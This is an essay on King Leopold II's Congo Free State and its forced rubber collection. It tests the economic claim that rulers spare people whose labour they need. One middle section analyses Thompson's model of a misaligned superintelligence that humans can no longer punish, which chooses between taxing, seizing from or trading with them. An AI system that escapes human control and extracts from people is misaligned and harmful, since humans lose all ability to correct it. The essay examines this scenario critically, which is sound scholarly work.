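# The Congo Free State and mass atrocity by rulers who depended on local labour

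## The Congo Free State and its need for Congolese labour

The Congo Free State, in Central Africa, covered roughly the territory of today's Democratic Republic of the Congo. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it from 1885 to 1908 as his private possession, not as a Belgian colony. He governed from Brussels as an absolute monarch and never visited the Congo. The state lost money for years, until wild rubber made it profitable in the later 1890s. Congolese villagers gathered the rubber in the forest under compulsion. To maintain the supply, the state's soldiers and the armed men of private companies held families hostage and mutilated and killed villagers, and the population fell steeply. This history bears on whether rulers will spare people because they need their labour.

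### How Leopold acquired the territory

Leopold wanted a colony, an ambition most Belgian politicians did not share. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded an association whose stated aims were scientific and philanthropic. He then hired Henry Morton Stanley, a Welsh-American explorer who had just crossed the region. Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley built a road from the lower Congo to Stanley Pool, put steamers on the upper river and collected treaties in which chiefs signed away their land, generally without being able to read them. The International Association of the Congo, which Leopold controlled, presented these treaties to other governments as the basis for its claim to a state.

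The United States recognised the Association in April 1884. Most of the European powers followed during the Berlin Conference, which met from November 1884 to February 1885 to settle questions of trade and territory in Africa. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, attributes this recognition to Leopold's skill in exploiting the powers' rivalries. No power wanted the Congo basin to go to a competitor, and Leopold promised all of them free access to it. France also obtained the right of first refusal if he gave up the territory.

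In April 1885 the Belgian parliament allowed Leopold to become sovereign of the Congo as well, on condition that the two countries share only their king, and in August he announced the new state to the powers. *The Belgian Congo and the Berlin Act* (Keith, 1919) puts its area at about 900,000 square miles. In Keith's view, only conscience, public opinion and the vague terms of the Berlin conference's treaty restrained Leopold.

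### Why the state ran at a loss

That treaty, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*, was vague about the treatment of Africans and quite precise about trade. Article 6 bound the ruling powers to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes" and improve their condition. Article 4 kept imports free of duty, with a review after twenty years, and Article 5 forbade trade monopolies.

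Customs duties would have been the easiest tax to collect for a government with a few posts near the coast. Without them, Leopold could tax exports, but the Congo as yet had only some ivory and hardly any rubber to export. By 1889 the state was spending 3 million francs a year and taking in only half a million, excluding the king's contributions. These figures come from Keith, a barrister and former Colonial Office official who was arguing for a revision of the Berlin treaty and disliked Leopold's regime. For the administrative record, though, Keith relied heavily on a Belgian historian who admired the king.

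Leopold covered the gap with his own fortune and loans. He spent between 10 and 12.5 million francs on the Congo from 1879 to 1890. A lottery loan of 1887 sold only about two thirds of its planned amount. In 1890 the Belgian state lent him a further 25 million francs, 5 million at once and the rest over ten years. In return, it acquired the right to annex the Congo once it had paid the last instalment.

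The Free State also gained permission to charge import duties the same year. An international conference in Brussels had met to agree on measures against the slave trade, and Leopold's side could point out that suppressing slavers cost money. In a declaration of 2 July 1890, later printed in The London Gazette, the participants accepted that the new obligations required new resources and allowed duties of up to 10 per cent. The concession took effect only in 1892 because ratification was slow, and the duties never raised as much as Leopold had expected.

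Meanwhile Leopold's costs were rising. In the state's first years, Roes writes, its presence was a loose network of armed trading posts along the rivers. Traders linked to Zanzibar, who dealt in slaves and ivory, held much of the east. Around 1890 the state began to conquer territory it had until then only claimed. It fought the eastern traders from 1892 to 1894 and sent repeated expeditions towards the Nile. By Keith's reckoning, the Nile expeditions alone cost at least 2 million francs a year for fifteen years, four times the state's own income in 1889, and gained it almost nothing. The Free State's army, the Force Publique, grew to 16,000 African soldiers under 358 European officers. Volunteers had proved too expensive, so the state began conscripting soldiers in 1891.

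Historians differ on why Leopold sought revenue. Popular accounts stress his appetite for personal profit. Roes sees an essentially political project, in which the king wanted money for imperial expansion in Africa and monumental building in Belgium. Either way, his demand for income had no natural limit, because he wanted to do more than balance the budget and had decided that the Congo should supply the money.

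### The land decrees

In 1885 the state issued an ordinance that claimed all vacant land and forbade anyone to evict Congolese people from land they occupied. How much land the state could claim therefore depended on what counted as occupied. Villagers cultivated small plots but also used the forest around them. Instructions that the state later dated to 1886 counted land as occupied if people exploited it in any manner, which would have protected much of that forest. The state did not publish these instructions for twenty years and, according to Keith, never acted on them. Its officials treated land as vacant if it had no dwelling or garden, and most of the country had neither.

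In 1891 the state began to enforce a claim to whatever grew or lived on this land. A decree of 21 September, which Leopold kept out of the official bulletin, ordered the commissioners of three northern districts to secure its produce for the state, above all ivory and rubber. Three circulars of 1892 forbade Congolese people to sell such produce, forbade traders to buy it and closed part of the north to all trade. The rubber that villagers cut in nearby forests now legally belonged to the state.

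Trading companies protested that this was the kind of monopoly the Berlin treaty prohibited. The state answered, citing opinions from eminent international lawyers, that an owner who develops his own property is not restricting trade. This argument was weak because the owner was also the government and claimed most of the country as its property. Several of Leopold's long-standing supporters rejected it, and Camille Janssen, the governor-general, resigned.

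Leopold gave in to the traders on some points in a decree of 30 October 1892, and the division of the country that followed lasted, with changes, until the end of his rule. About half the territory, including nearly everything north of the equator, became the state domain, or *domaine privé*. There the state collected rubber and ivory through its own officials or granted concessions, territories in which a private company held the sole right to collect rubber and could force the inhabitants to supply it as a tax.

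The two largest rubber concessions dated from 1892. The Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, known as Abir, received the basin of the Maringa and Lopori rivers for thirty years, and an Antwerp company, the Anversoise, received the basin of the Mongala for fifty. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by the economists Lowes and Montero, shows from the original contracts that they defined the concessions by rivers because Europeans knew so little of the interior. The state took 2 per cent of the companies' profits and had a much larger interest as a shareholder. The paper describes Leopold himself as the majority stakeholder in both firms.

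In March 1896 Leopold set aside another 250,000 square kilometres in the centre of the country, about eight times the area of Belgium, as a crown domain. Its revenue went to him, largely for public buildings in Belgium. Katanga, the mineral-rich south-east, remained closed to outside traders, and the state and a chartered company owned it jointly. Trade was nominally free in the remaining areas, the most important of which was the Kasai basin in the south. Many companies moved there in 1897 and competed, disastrously in Keith's judgement, until Leopold persuaded them at the end of 1901 to merge and take the state as a partner.

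### A tax in labour

The state owned the rubber but needed people to collect it from the forest, and it used taxation to make them do so. In 1892 it imposed a tax worth between 6 and 24 francs a year. Congolese villagers had no francs and could hardly earn any, because the state had reserved for itself the two things they might have sold, so they had to pay the tax in labour. The head of each state post or company station could decide how much rubber a village owed and what payment, if any, it received in return.

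Roes notes that officials defended forced labour by arguing that colonised peoples should bear the cost of their own administration and that, where no money circulated, they could do so only in kind. But the state itself helped keep money from circulating. Its budget combined rubber it had bought with rubber it had taken as tax under a single heading, as products of the domain and taxes in kind.

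### The rubber boom

All this might have produced very little without a surge in demand for rubber. The pneumatic tyre came into use around 1890, first on bicycles and later on motor cars. Frank and Musacchio, in *Overview of the Rubber Market, 1870-1930*, attribute the start of the boom to the bicycle and its acceleration after 1900 to the car. The price of rubber, already high, rose from an average of £401 a ton in the early 1880s to £459 between 1900 and 1904.

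The Congo's rubber exports rose from 30 tons in 1887 to 2,000 tons in 1897, according to Lock's *The Trade In Wild Rubber*. Even then the Free State was a modest supplier compared with Brazil, which exported more than 15,000 tons of its best-known variety in 1890 and 28,000 in 1901. But 2,000 tons was a great deal for the treasury of a poor government. The state's revenue rose from 5.5 million francs in 1893 to 26 million in 1900 and nearly 31 million in 1901.

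Harms (1975) points out in *The end of red rubber* that the figure for 1900 is a budget estimate, that actual income was usually higher than the estimates, and that 3 million of the 26 million francs still came from the Belgian treasury and Leopold. Even so, the change is clear, because ten years earlier the state could not have survived without such help.

### Why the rubber needed Congolese hands

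Most of this rubber came from *Landolphia*, a genus of woody vines that climb rainforest trees. The vines grew wild and scattered, so a collector had to find one, often by climbing, cut it and gather the latex by hand. Some men smeared the latex over their bodies and, once it had set, pulled it off along with their hair. The vines were more delicate than the rubber trees of West Africa and died easily when cut. As they grew scarce, men had to walk further. Lowes and Montero, citing earlier research by Harms, report that men around Baringa, in the Abir concession, spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest.

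Gathering rubber required almost no capital and no training by an employer. The companies shipped the rubber out by river, so they did not need roads. Labour was the main input, and a concession's output depended on how many people it could send into the forest and how much each brought back.

Europeans could not have done this work themselves. About 3,000 of them lived in the whole country in 1900, one for every 780 square kilometres, and a company post usually had one or two. Roes argues that direct control of labour was also impossible because the state was rudimentary, the rubber area enormous and the population thinly spread, so the companies instead set quotas and posted armed African sentries in the villages.

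There was also no machine for gathering the rubber. Workers had to search dense forest for individual plants, and mechanising the work would have required growing the plants in rows first. Planters in Southeast Asia eventually did this with the Brazilian rubber tree, but a tree took six to eight years to yield good rubber, and plantations also needed many workers. Harms notes that plantations of this kind produced no significant quantity of rubber in the Congo until the 1940s.

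The Free State brought in foreigners for other work, but its experience with the railway suggests that imported labour would have served badly for collecting rubber. It hired soldiers from Zanzibar and West Africa in its early years, and men of many nations built the railway from the port of Matadi to Stanley Pool. Construction began in 1890 and took eight years, partly because labour was short and workers died in large numbers. In 1896 Britain forbade recruitment for the Congo in its territories. Imported rubber collectors would also have been harder to feed and supervise than a railway gang, because they would have had to spread out through unfamiliar forest instead of working in one place.

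Brazil offers a second comparison, because employers there did bring rubber tappers into the Amazon from other regions. According to Frank and Musacchio, this was expensive because employers lent each man the cost of his journey and most of his provisions came from outside by boat. Congolese villagers already lived near the vines and grew their own food. They also fed the state's posts and, before the railway opened, carried its cargo up from the lower river, including dismantled steamers. These cases strongly suggest that no imported workforce could have replaced the Congolese at a bearable cost, though this remains an inference because no one tried to replace them in rubber collection on any significant scale.

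Belgium annexed the Free State in November 1908 and made it a colony, the Belgian Congo, after campaigners in Britain, the United States and Belgium itself had called for reform.

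## The argument that a ruler will not destroy the people he needs

Leopold depended on Congolese villagers for his rubber, and on the rubber for much of his revenue. On the face of it, every villager whom his soldiers killed or crippled cost him money. The argument from dependence generalises this thought: a ruler who needs people's labour will refrain from mass violence against them out of self-interest, even if he cares nothing for them. Economists have used reasoning of this kind to explain why life under a settled dictator may be better than life among competing armed bands, and one economist has lately extended it to artificial intelligence (AI). In full, the argument has five premises:

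1. The ruler needs the people's labour and has no substitute for it.
2. Violence against them lowers what he gets from it.
3. He is patient enough, and secure enough in power, for future losses to count.
4. He controls those who act for him.
5. The people can leave or withhold their work.

The first two premises imply that violence also harms the ruler. Much of that harm is income lost later, so it can restrain him only if he expects to still be in power then and cares about that loss now. His restraint also achieves little if his officers profit from violence he would rather avoid. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people who act for you to serve your interests when theirs differ and you cannot watch them.

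The fifth premise is that the people have some power of their own. One version of the argument is meant to work without it, since a ruler might spare even people who are completely trapped because ruined people produce less. But the premise is essential when the ruler holds back for fear that people will move to a rival or stop producing.

### How benign such a ruler would be

A ruler could be called "benign" if the population survives under him, if individuals are safe from violence, or if he treats people decently. The argument's premises support some of these outcomes much more strongly than others.

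The argument best supports the claim that the people will survive, because a ruler who will need workers next year loses heavily if there are none. Even so, he needs only as many workers as earn him the most, which may be fewer than the present population. His need for labour does not directly protect people who are too old or too ill to work.

Safety from violence is harder to derive, because it depends on how easily a ruler who needs a workforce can do without any particular worker or village. Suppose a thousand villages each deliver 100 baskets of rubber, and destroying one frightens each of the others into delivering one more basket. The ruler loses 100 baskets and gains 999, so the massacre increases his supply even though he needs the villagers as a group as much as before. The second premise would protect individuals only if it held for every act of violence, including those that frighten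 other people into working harder.

The premises give the ruler a reason to treat people decently only where this increases their output, as feeding them and treating their illnesses might. The fifth premise offers the best hope of anything more, because workers with a good outside option (something better to do if they refuse the work or leave) can insist on better terms.

### Olson's roving and stationary bandits

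The best-known economic theory of this kind began with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) describes reading about one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed his territory heavily but also hunted down bandits and defeated the large roving army of a leader known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why they would prefer a thief who stayed to one who soon left.

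A roving bandit has little reason to leave anything behind, since he will not be there to collect it later. His victims stop producing what they expect to lose, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, in Olson's terms, monopolises theft in one territory and turns it into regular taxation. He takes only part of what people produce, because they will produce more if they can keep the rest. He also has "an incentive to prohibit the murder or maiming of his subjects", since they all pay him tax.

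Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. If the ruler receives a third of any increase in national income, he gains by spending on order, roads or other public goods until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to that income, one of which comes back to him. The same stake limits his taxes, because each increase in the rate discourages some production. He stops raising the rate when collecting one more dollar would reduce national income by three dollars, since his share of that loss would cancel his gain.

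*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1996) turned the theory into a mathematical model. McGuire and Olson argue that a bandit leader who can hold a territory does better by announcing a fixed rate of theft and providing order than by roving. They also prove that a democratic majority takes less than he does, because heavier taxes also reduce what the majority earns in the market. In Olson's earlier figures, a majority that earned a third of the country's market income would lose two dollars by collecting the last dollar of tax that the bandit takes, one in revenue and one in earnings.

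Olson's theory predicts heavy extraction. His autocrat sets taxes at the rate that brings in the most revenue, and there is no natural limit to how much he wants, because he wants armies, prestige and larger domains as well as palaces. Leopold's expeditions towards the Nile fit this description well. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. But a rancher also sends cattle to slaughter, so the comparison gives more reason to expect a population to survive than to expect its members to be safe.

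Economists disagree about how much the subjects gain. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, uses a simple model to compare rule by a single ruler with anarchy. Under anarchy, producers spend half their time guarding their goods and lose half of what they make to bandits, so they keep a quarter of what they could have made undisturbed. A ruler who employs a fifth of the population as guards gets rid of the bandits, and total output rises by 60 per cent, but he takes the whole increase and each producer still ends up with a quarter. If the ruler is also better than the bandits at extracting goods, the producer keeps only about 15 per cent and is worse off than under anarchy. The exact figures depend on the formulas Skaperdas chose, but in the model a ruler can have a strong incentive to increase production even when the producers gain nothing from it.

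*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises the more basic objection that Olson treats the ruler roughly as a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao may not have been. A ruler who values ideological change or the destruction of enemies above revenue can know exactly how much revenue violence will lose him and still choose it. This objection matters less for Leopold, whose political projects required money.

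Olson himself stressed another limit, the ruler's time horizon. An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. One who has no reason to consider future output at all behaves like a roving bandit. Olson adds that war can shorten a ruler's horizon for a particular territory by making his future borders uncertain, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere. Olson also did not expect suffering by itself to bring such rulers down. He writes that determined autocrats, from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, have survived while inflicting a great deal of it.

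### Thompson's misaligned superintelligence

Olson's point about time horizons was informal, and Skaperdas notes that Olson's model with McGuire is static and contains no formal argument about them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) adds time to the calculation and replaces the human ruler with an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans. He assumes the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it.

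Thompson starts with a case in which human governments can still punish theft by the system, for instance by cutting its electricity or computing power. The threat works if carrying it out would harm humans less than the theft would. He then supposes that humans are too weak to punish the system and asks what else might hold it back.

His first answer is that people can move production to a rival. In his scenario, several equally powerful AI systems each control an area, and none can steal from another. The local system can take all the zinc or "skim" part of it. If it ever takes everything, people permanently move some of their productive capacity to a rival's area and the local system's income falls, so a patient system skims.

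This version needs the fifth premise, because people must be able to leave. It also needs a rival that takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might have little use for zinc or be more benevolent, but if all the rivals are equally greedy, people gain nothing by moving. Skaperdas is much more pessimistic about competition. His rulers cannot bind themselves to low taxes, so they compete by fighting over territory and the producers in it. In the extreme case, where new rulers can enter freely, three eighths of the population become warriors and output falls to its level under anarchy. Patience can make the fighting worse, because the winner enjoys his gains for longer. Thompson avoids this outcome by assuming that each system is secure in its own area.

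Thompson's second answer applies Olson's encompassing interest to a single AI system that has trapped humanity and that nobody can flee or punish. The system could still choose to tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. Thompson argues that it could gain from human output even if it were better than humans at producing zinc, for example, because its computing power might be worth more in other uses. This is weaker than the first premise, because the system could replace human labour by giving up some of those uses. If it became self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could maintain and extend themselves without human labour, it would have little reason to steal but might still harm people as a side effect. For that case Thompson makes a different argument, in which humans pay the system to limit the damage.

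### When taxing pays better than seizing everything

The ruler's choice between taxing and seizing depends on three amounts and on how much he values future income. Let S be what he gains by seizing everything now, T the tax he could collect each year instead, and s the lower yearly income left after a seizure. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year's income is worth to him today. At δ = 0.9, he values 100 francs next year as much as 90 francs now.

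If he taxes for ever, the total value to him today is

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ).

If he seizes everything, he gets S at once and s in each later year:

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ).

He prefers to tax when T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging this gives Thompson's condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra income from seizing in the first year. Thompson describes the left-hand side as the discounted value of the output the ruler loses by seizing. Dividing both sides by S − s gives (S − T)/(S − s), the lowest discount factor at which he will tax.

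Suppose that a ruler can either collect 40 in tax every period (T = 40) or seize everything, which yields 100 now and 10 in each later period (S = 100, s = 10). He does better by taxing if his discount factor, δ, is above 60/90, or two thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 to him today and seizing everything is worth 190.

If the same ruler has a 30 per cent chance each year of losing the territory for good, his effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), because he receives next year's income only if he still holds the land. This is below the threshold, so he seizes.

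| Effective discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 190 | Taxes |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 120 | 120 | Indifferent |
| 0.63 | 108 | 117 | Seizes |

With these figures, a yearly risk of about 26 per cent is enough to change the ruler's decision, even though he is no greedier or less patient by temperament than before. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. But the third premise also requires a secure hold on the territory, which a long life alone does not provide.

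The result is just as sensitive to s, the income left after a seizure. Raising s from 10 to 30 raises the threshold to 60/70, or about 0.86. If s is 40, the ruler can seize everything and still collect as much in later years as he would have by taxing, so he seizes however patient he is.

Thompson expects income to fall after a seizure mainly because people who have lost everything have less incentive to produce. He adds in a note that a seizure could also destroy labour and capital. The incentive effect assumes that people can decide how hard to work. A ruler who can force them to keep producing avoids much of this loss, and then only the physical damage restrains him. So even the version of the argument for trapped people tacitly relies on a mild form of the fifth premise, unless violence alone destroys enough of the workforce to reduce income.

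Thompson assumes the fourth premise. He mentions an earlier argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip-maximising system might restrain itself because it could not control the other AI systems it sent to gather resources. Thompson chooses to consider the harder case, in which the system is strong enough to control them. This assumption removes one possible restraint on the system and also rules out violence by subordinates that their ruler would prefer to avoid.

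Thompson suggests the system might even limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would produce more. Olson saw the same incentive in human autocrats but doubted it would achieve much, because no court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, and subjects who know this never fully trust him.

### Withholding output

Thompson's third version gives the system only one opportunity to take anything from humans, so it has no long-term stake in them. Humans move first. If they build up a large stock of zinc, the system steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the system does better to ignore them than to steal so little. It can also pay them in advance for zinc they have yet to produce. This still takes some patience, but only enough to wait for one delivery. Thompson finds that the system will pay in advance if its discount factor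 for the time between payment and delivery is at least I/E, where I is what it earns by ignoring humans and E is what the trade is worth to it. If I is 60 and E is 80, the factor must be at least 0.75.

In Thompson's own payoffs, humans get their best available outcome in this scenario when the system is patient enough to trade, although he presents the scenario as his bleakest. Under an encompassing interest, by contrast, they pay tax and get nothing in return. Humans do so well here because the system can steal from them, pay them or ignore them, but cannot force them to produce.

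The argument comes from African history. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes trade around the upper Zambezi and the Kasai in the second half of the nineteenth century, an area that reached into the south of what became the Free State. Villagers there supplied ivory, beeswax and wild rubber to caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, whose better guns often made robbery easy. The villagers kept few goods in stock and let traders pay in advance with cloth, alcohol or tobacco, then delivered the goods over months or years. A trader who was waiting for rubber had a reason to leave his debtors unharmed, and even to protect them from other traders.

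Leeson draws on the reports of about 20 European travellers. References to this kind of credit are rare in the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade, and common in the second half. Leeson's explanation is that villagers could leave rubber in the forest until someone had paid for it but could not withhold themselves from slave raiders. Credit may also have spread for other reasons, since suppliers with little capital often need an advance. The distinction still matters for the fifth premise, because withholding goods protects people much less from someone who can seize them than from a robber who wants the goods. One trader in Leeson's account, Hassani of Dugumbe, settled a chief's unpaid debt by taking ten men and ten goats.

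Thompson concludes from his three versions that the worst outcome, in which the system takes everything people have, can happen only if humans can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system is too impatient to consider the future. His payoffs measure zinc gained and lost. They do not separately represent killing or injuring some people to make others work, so his conclusion is little evidence about whether individuals would be safe.

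Thompson discusses slavery only in his conclusion, where he treats it as a form of encompassing interest. A slave-owner has a right to another person's output and does not pay the market price for it. Thompson argues that a patient owner will give his slaves food, healthcare and even education whenever these increase what he can extract over the long term. Self-interest would thus provide "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", even for enslaved people. This claim depends on torture reducing output, a condition Thompson states himself. If beating a worker or locking up his wife makes him bring in more rubber, the cruelty is not gratuitous in this sense, and the owner's self-interest favours it.

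## How rubber was collected by force

In the Abir concession, armed men routinely beat rubber collectors and locked up their wives. Missionaries who lived in the concession described these practices, as did a British consul who visited in 1903 and a commission of inquiry, appointed by Leopold, that took evidence there in the winter of 1904–05. Much later, the historian Robert Harms reconstructed the company's methods, partly from the records of its posts.

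The consul, Roger Casement, had known the upper Congo since the 1880s. In the summer of 1903 he went back to look into reports of abuses, and from 29 August to 3 September he stayed at Bongandanga, an Abir post on the Lopori river. The British government published his report in 1904, after replacing the names of most people and villages with letters. Casement saw some of what he described and learned the rest through interpreters, often from people with a grievance against the state or a company. He did not believe everything they told him.

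### From the census to the rubber market

Abir operated from a network of posts, which grew from 11 in 1898 to 49 by 1903. The European agents in charge of a new post toured the surrounding villages and counted the adult men. According to Lowes and Montero, who draw on Harms, this count determined each village's quota. Each man owed about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. Rubber lost about half its weight as it dried, so he had to bring in about 8 kilograms of fresh rubber.

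The amount of rubber demanded varied between posts. At Bongandanga in 1903 it was 3 kilograms of dry rubber, and an agent showed Casement the lists in which the company had named the men and assessed them by age and strength. *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the Administration*, Macalpine's English summary of the commission's findings, gives the labour tax's nominal limit as 40 hours a month. The men around Baringa worked about ten days a fortnight, which was several times that limit.

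Every two weeks the men carried their rubber to the post under armed guard. Casement watched 242 of them arrive from a district about 20 miles away. An agent sat on his verandah and weighed each man's rubber. If there was enough, the man took it to a store, where 80 to 100 others were cutting rubber into pieces while sentries with rifles stood at the corners. If it was well short, sentries took him away. Casement saw them drag one man off and force him to the ground, and when he struggled one of them hit him in the mouth and drew blood. The post had its own prison, which the agents called the *maison des otages*, or hostage house. Casement later counted 15 men and youths making mats under guard outside it, and the agents told him these were defaulters from the previous market.

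The company paid for the rubber in knives, machetes, beads and a little salt. Casement visited three of the men at home and worked out what they had earned. They had walked two days to reach the vines and had been away for five or six days in all. Together they had brought in at least 7 kilograms of rubber, which Casement valued at about 49 francs. The goods they received were worth 2.25 francs at local prices.

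Casement asked several company men what kind of transaction this was. One called it a tax, although the company kept the proceeds and entered them in its books as trade. Another called it trade, but no one else could buy the rubber, and he could not explain the armed guards or the prison. Most eventually conceded that it was forced labour, which they thought was good for people who would otherwise be idle.

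### Sentries, chiefs and food

Each post had two armed forces. Lowes and Montero put the first at 25 to 80 "post sentries" with rifles, who lived at the post and went out to punish villages or put down revolts. The second was 65 to 100 "village sentries" with muzzle-loading cap-guns, who lived among the people and made sure the men went to the forest. The company recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because it expected outsiders to be more willing to use violence.

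If all 49 posts were staffed on this scale, Abir had between 3,200 and 4,900 armed men living in villages. Casement's estimate was similar, at 3,000. He knew of only about twenty posts, each with a government allowance of 25 rifles, and guessed that the company had issued six cap-guns for every permitted rifle. Both figures are estimates, but they imply that sentries lived in most villages of the concession, which Casement also believed from what he saw.

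One sentry in each village served as *kapita*, or head sentry, and recruited eight to ten bodyguards. Lowes and Montero describe how he established himself by humiliating the men the village respected. He made the heads of lineages carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves, and he whipped or killed people who challenged him. Most able-bodied men were away in the forest, so few were left to resist. In time some sentries took over the headmen's work of settling disputes, and also took the headmen's wives and daughters. Casement came across two sentries judging a quarrel near Bongandanga and noted that such men charged for their verdicts.

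The villagers had to feed the sentries, who took the food, women and goods they wanted. Some sentries left after a year with five or six wives, whom they then sold. But the company could dismiss, imprison or flog a sentry who failed to deliver the quota, or fine him up to half his pay. The European agents above him earned most of their income from commission on rubber.

Abir held chiefs responsible for their villages. Chiefs who refused to support the rubber collection risked being killed or replaced, and those who stayed in office went to prison when deliveries fell short. In July 1902 a single post recorded 44 chiefs in its prison. This record is among the strongest evidence about Abir because the company's own employees wrote it and had no reason to exaggerate. Casement heard that the chief of a village two miles from Bongandanga had spent six weeks in prison because another man had failed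 to deliver antelope meat. When the agent released the chief in June 1903, he was too weak to walk home. He collapsed on the way and died the next morning.

The posts collected a second tax in food, including meat. A typical post employed about ten workmen, seven servants and thirty canoemen as well as its riflemen, so it had roughly 70 to 130 people to feed. Villages close to the post owed food instead of rubber. They supplied cassava bread, bananas and poultry, and the older men had to hunt antelope and wild pig. Villages further away owed food and building materials as well as rubber.

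State posts outside the concession made similar demands, and Casement calculated the burden on one hamlet near Coquilhatville, the district capital. When he first saw it, the hamlet had 27 inhabitants, eight of them men. Every week it owed 150 rations of cassava bread, 95 rations of fish, 900 palm mats and two canoe-loads of firewood. These were worth 132 francs at local prices, but the state paid 21.30. People who knew local prices confirmed the figures. The chief had to buy some of the fish and mats from others, and when he could not pay a fine for an earlier shortfall, he pawned his young nephew for 50 francs. Casement first heard of the case when he met the boy in another man's household.

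### The penalties

At Bongandanga, a man who brought in too little rubber was usually imprisoned until the next market, about fifteen days later, and worked around the post in the meantime. Flogging with the *chicotte*, a whip of hippopotamus hide, was also common. The agent assured Casement that he did not treat prisoners badly, but other people told Casement that men often left the markets with whip marks, and that twice that year friends had carried home men who could not walk. Harms found reports of up to 200 lashes at Abir's posts, and of agents who tied men to platforms facing the sun or burned them with copal, a tree resin.

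The company deported men who continued to resist. The agent called deportation to the upper rivers an excellent idea but said the authorities had turned it down. However, a chief and about thirty of his people named men whom the company had sent to a post 340 miles away by water about eighteen months earlier. They said three had died and only two had come back. Harms's research supports the villagers, since he identified at least three Abir labour camps, two of them on the upper rivers.

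Taking hostages was often more convenient than punishing the collector, because a man in prison could not gather rubber. One Sunday, Casement was walking with the agent when two sentries brought in five men roped together by the neck, five women and six children. Their village owed food, and the sentries had caught them on the river on their way to fish. The agent let the children and one elderly woman go and imprisoned the rest. He said he preferred to seize women because supplies then came in faster. On 2 September Casement met fifteen more women under guard, held because their husbands owed meat. The next day he saw several elderly headmen crossing the river to hunt game in exchange for their wives' release. One husband brought his baby daughter to the mission because she had fallen ill without her mother, and the agent released the mother at the missionary's request.

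La Lulanga, a company that traded just downstream of the concession, did the same. In a village on a small tributary, Casement found two of its sentries guarding fifteen women, eleven of whom they had seized for rubber. Five of the women were nursing infants and three were about to give birth. At night the sentries tied them together by the neck or ankle. The chief sentry apparently took Casement for a missionary and did not realise that his answers might harm his employer. He explained the method openly and said it saved a great deal of trouble. The company's representative later gave a different account, which Casement rejected because it contradicted what he had seen.

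Many hostages died. Harms gives figures of three to ten prisoner deaths a day in 1899 for two Abir posts, Bongandanga and Mompono. An employee from Lagos in the Anversoise concession told Casement that more than 100 women and children had starved to death in his custody. He blamed his superiors, who had ordered the arrests and left him without food to give the prisoners. The Free State's appeal court at Boma convicted him in 1901 but reduced his sentence, partly because the company's managers had encouraged their agents to disregard the lives of Africans. The judges added that even some state officials had tolerated the detention of women. Their finding is especially credible because they served the state whose officials they were criticising.

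Villages that resisted, or fell far behind, faced armed attack. Abir used its own riflemen for small operations and could call on the Force Publique for larger ones. In 1903 one Abir post received 17,600 cartridges. The agent at Bongandanga told Casement that fear of the army, more than his own few guns, made people obey. The army officer responsible for the concession was based near Abir's headquarters at Basankusu, travelled on the company's steamers and went out chiefly to punish villages for short deliveries. He also covered La Lulanga's territory. People in one village there told Casement that the officer had occupied it in about May 1903 because it owed rubber, and that his soldiers had killed two men.

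The state knew that companies had been fighting wars of their own. In a circular of October 1900, Governor-General Wahis complained that some had interpreted their police powers as a right to attack the population and had committed "the gravest abuses". He ordered that only state officers command military operations and that company rifles stay at the posts. In 1903, Casement met sentries who still carried weapons these rules forbade.

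The state's own soldiers were no less violent. Around Lake Mantumba, south of the concession, they fought the villagers for years in the 1890s to collect a rubber tax. One witness said an officer burned every house in her village, and Casement found the charred poles of another settlement still standing. People there fled when they saw his steamer because they took him for a government official.

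### Severed hands

Severed hands became the best-known symbol of the Free State. Soldiers and sentries took them in different circumstances, but most of the evidence concerns hands cut from the dead. Officers required a hand for each cartridge as proof that their men had not wasted ammunition or kept it for hunting. Lowes and Montero add that soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them until a European could collect them.

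A man Casement met on the upper river showed him an old diary that recorded a conversation in which a state officer explained this practice. A corporal had to return his unused cartridges and bring back a right hand for each cartridge he had fired. Three people captured by soldiers near Lake Mantumba described the same custom. One had carried baskets of hands for the soldiers, another had seen hands laid out in rows before an officer, and the third said that the same officer had counted 200. Casement cites no written order, but he reports that the soldiers never concealed that they were following instructions. Since an officer and captives both described the practice, there is little reason to doubt that it existed.

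It is much harder to establish how often this happened. The diarist noted that the state had used 6,000 cartridges on one river in six months, and concluded that it had killed or mutilated more than 6,000 people. This follows only if officers enforced the rule for every shot. The officer had died by the time Casement read the diary, so no one could question him. The figure of 17,600 cartridges at the Abir post is even less useful for counting victims, because it is the number delivered, and some may never have been fired.

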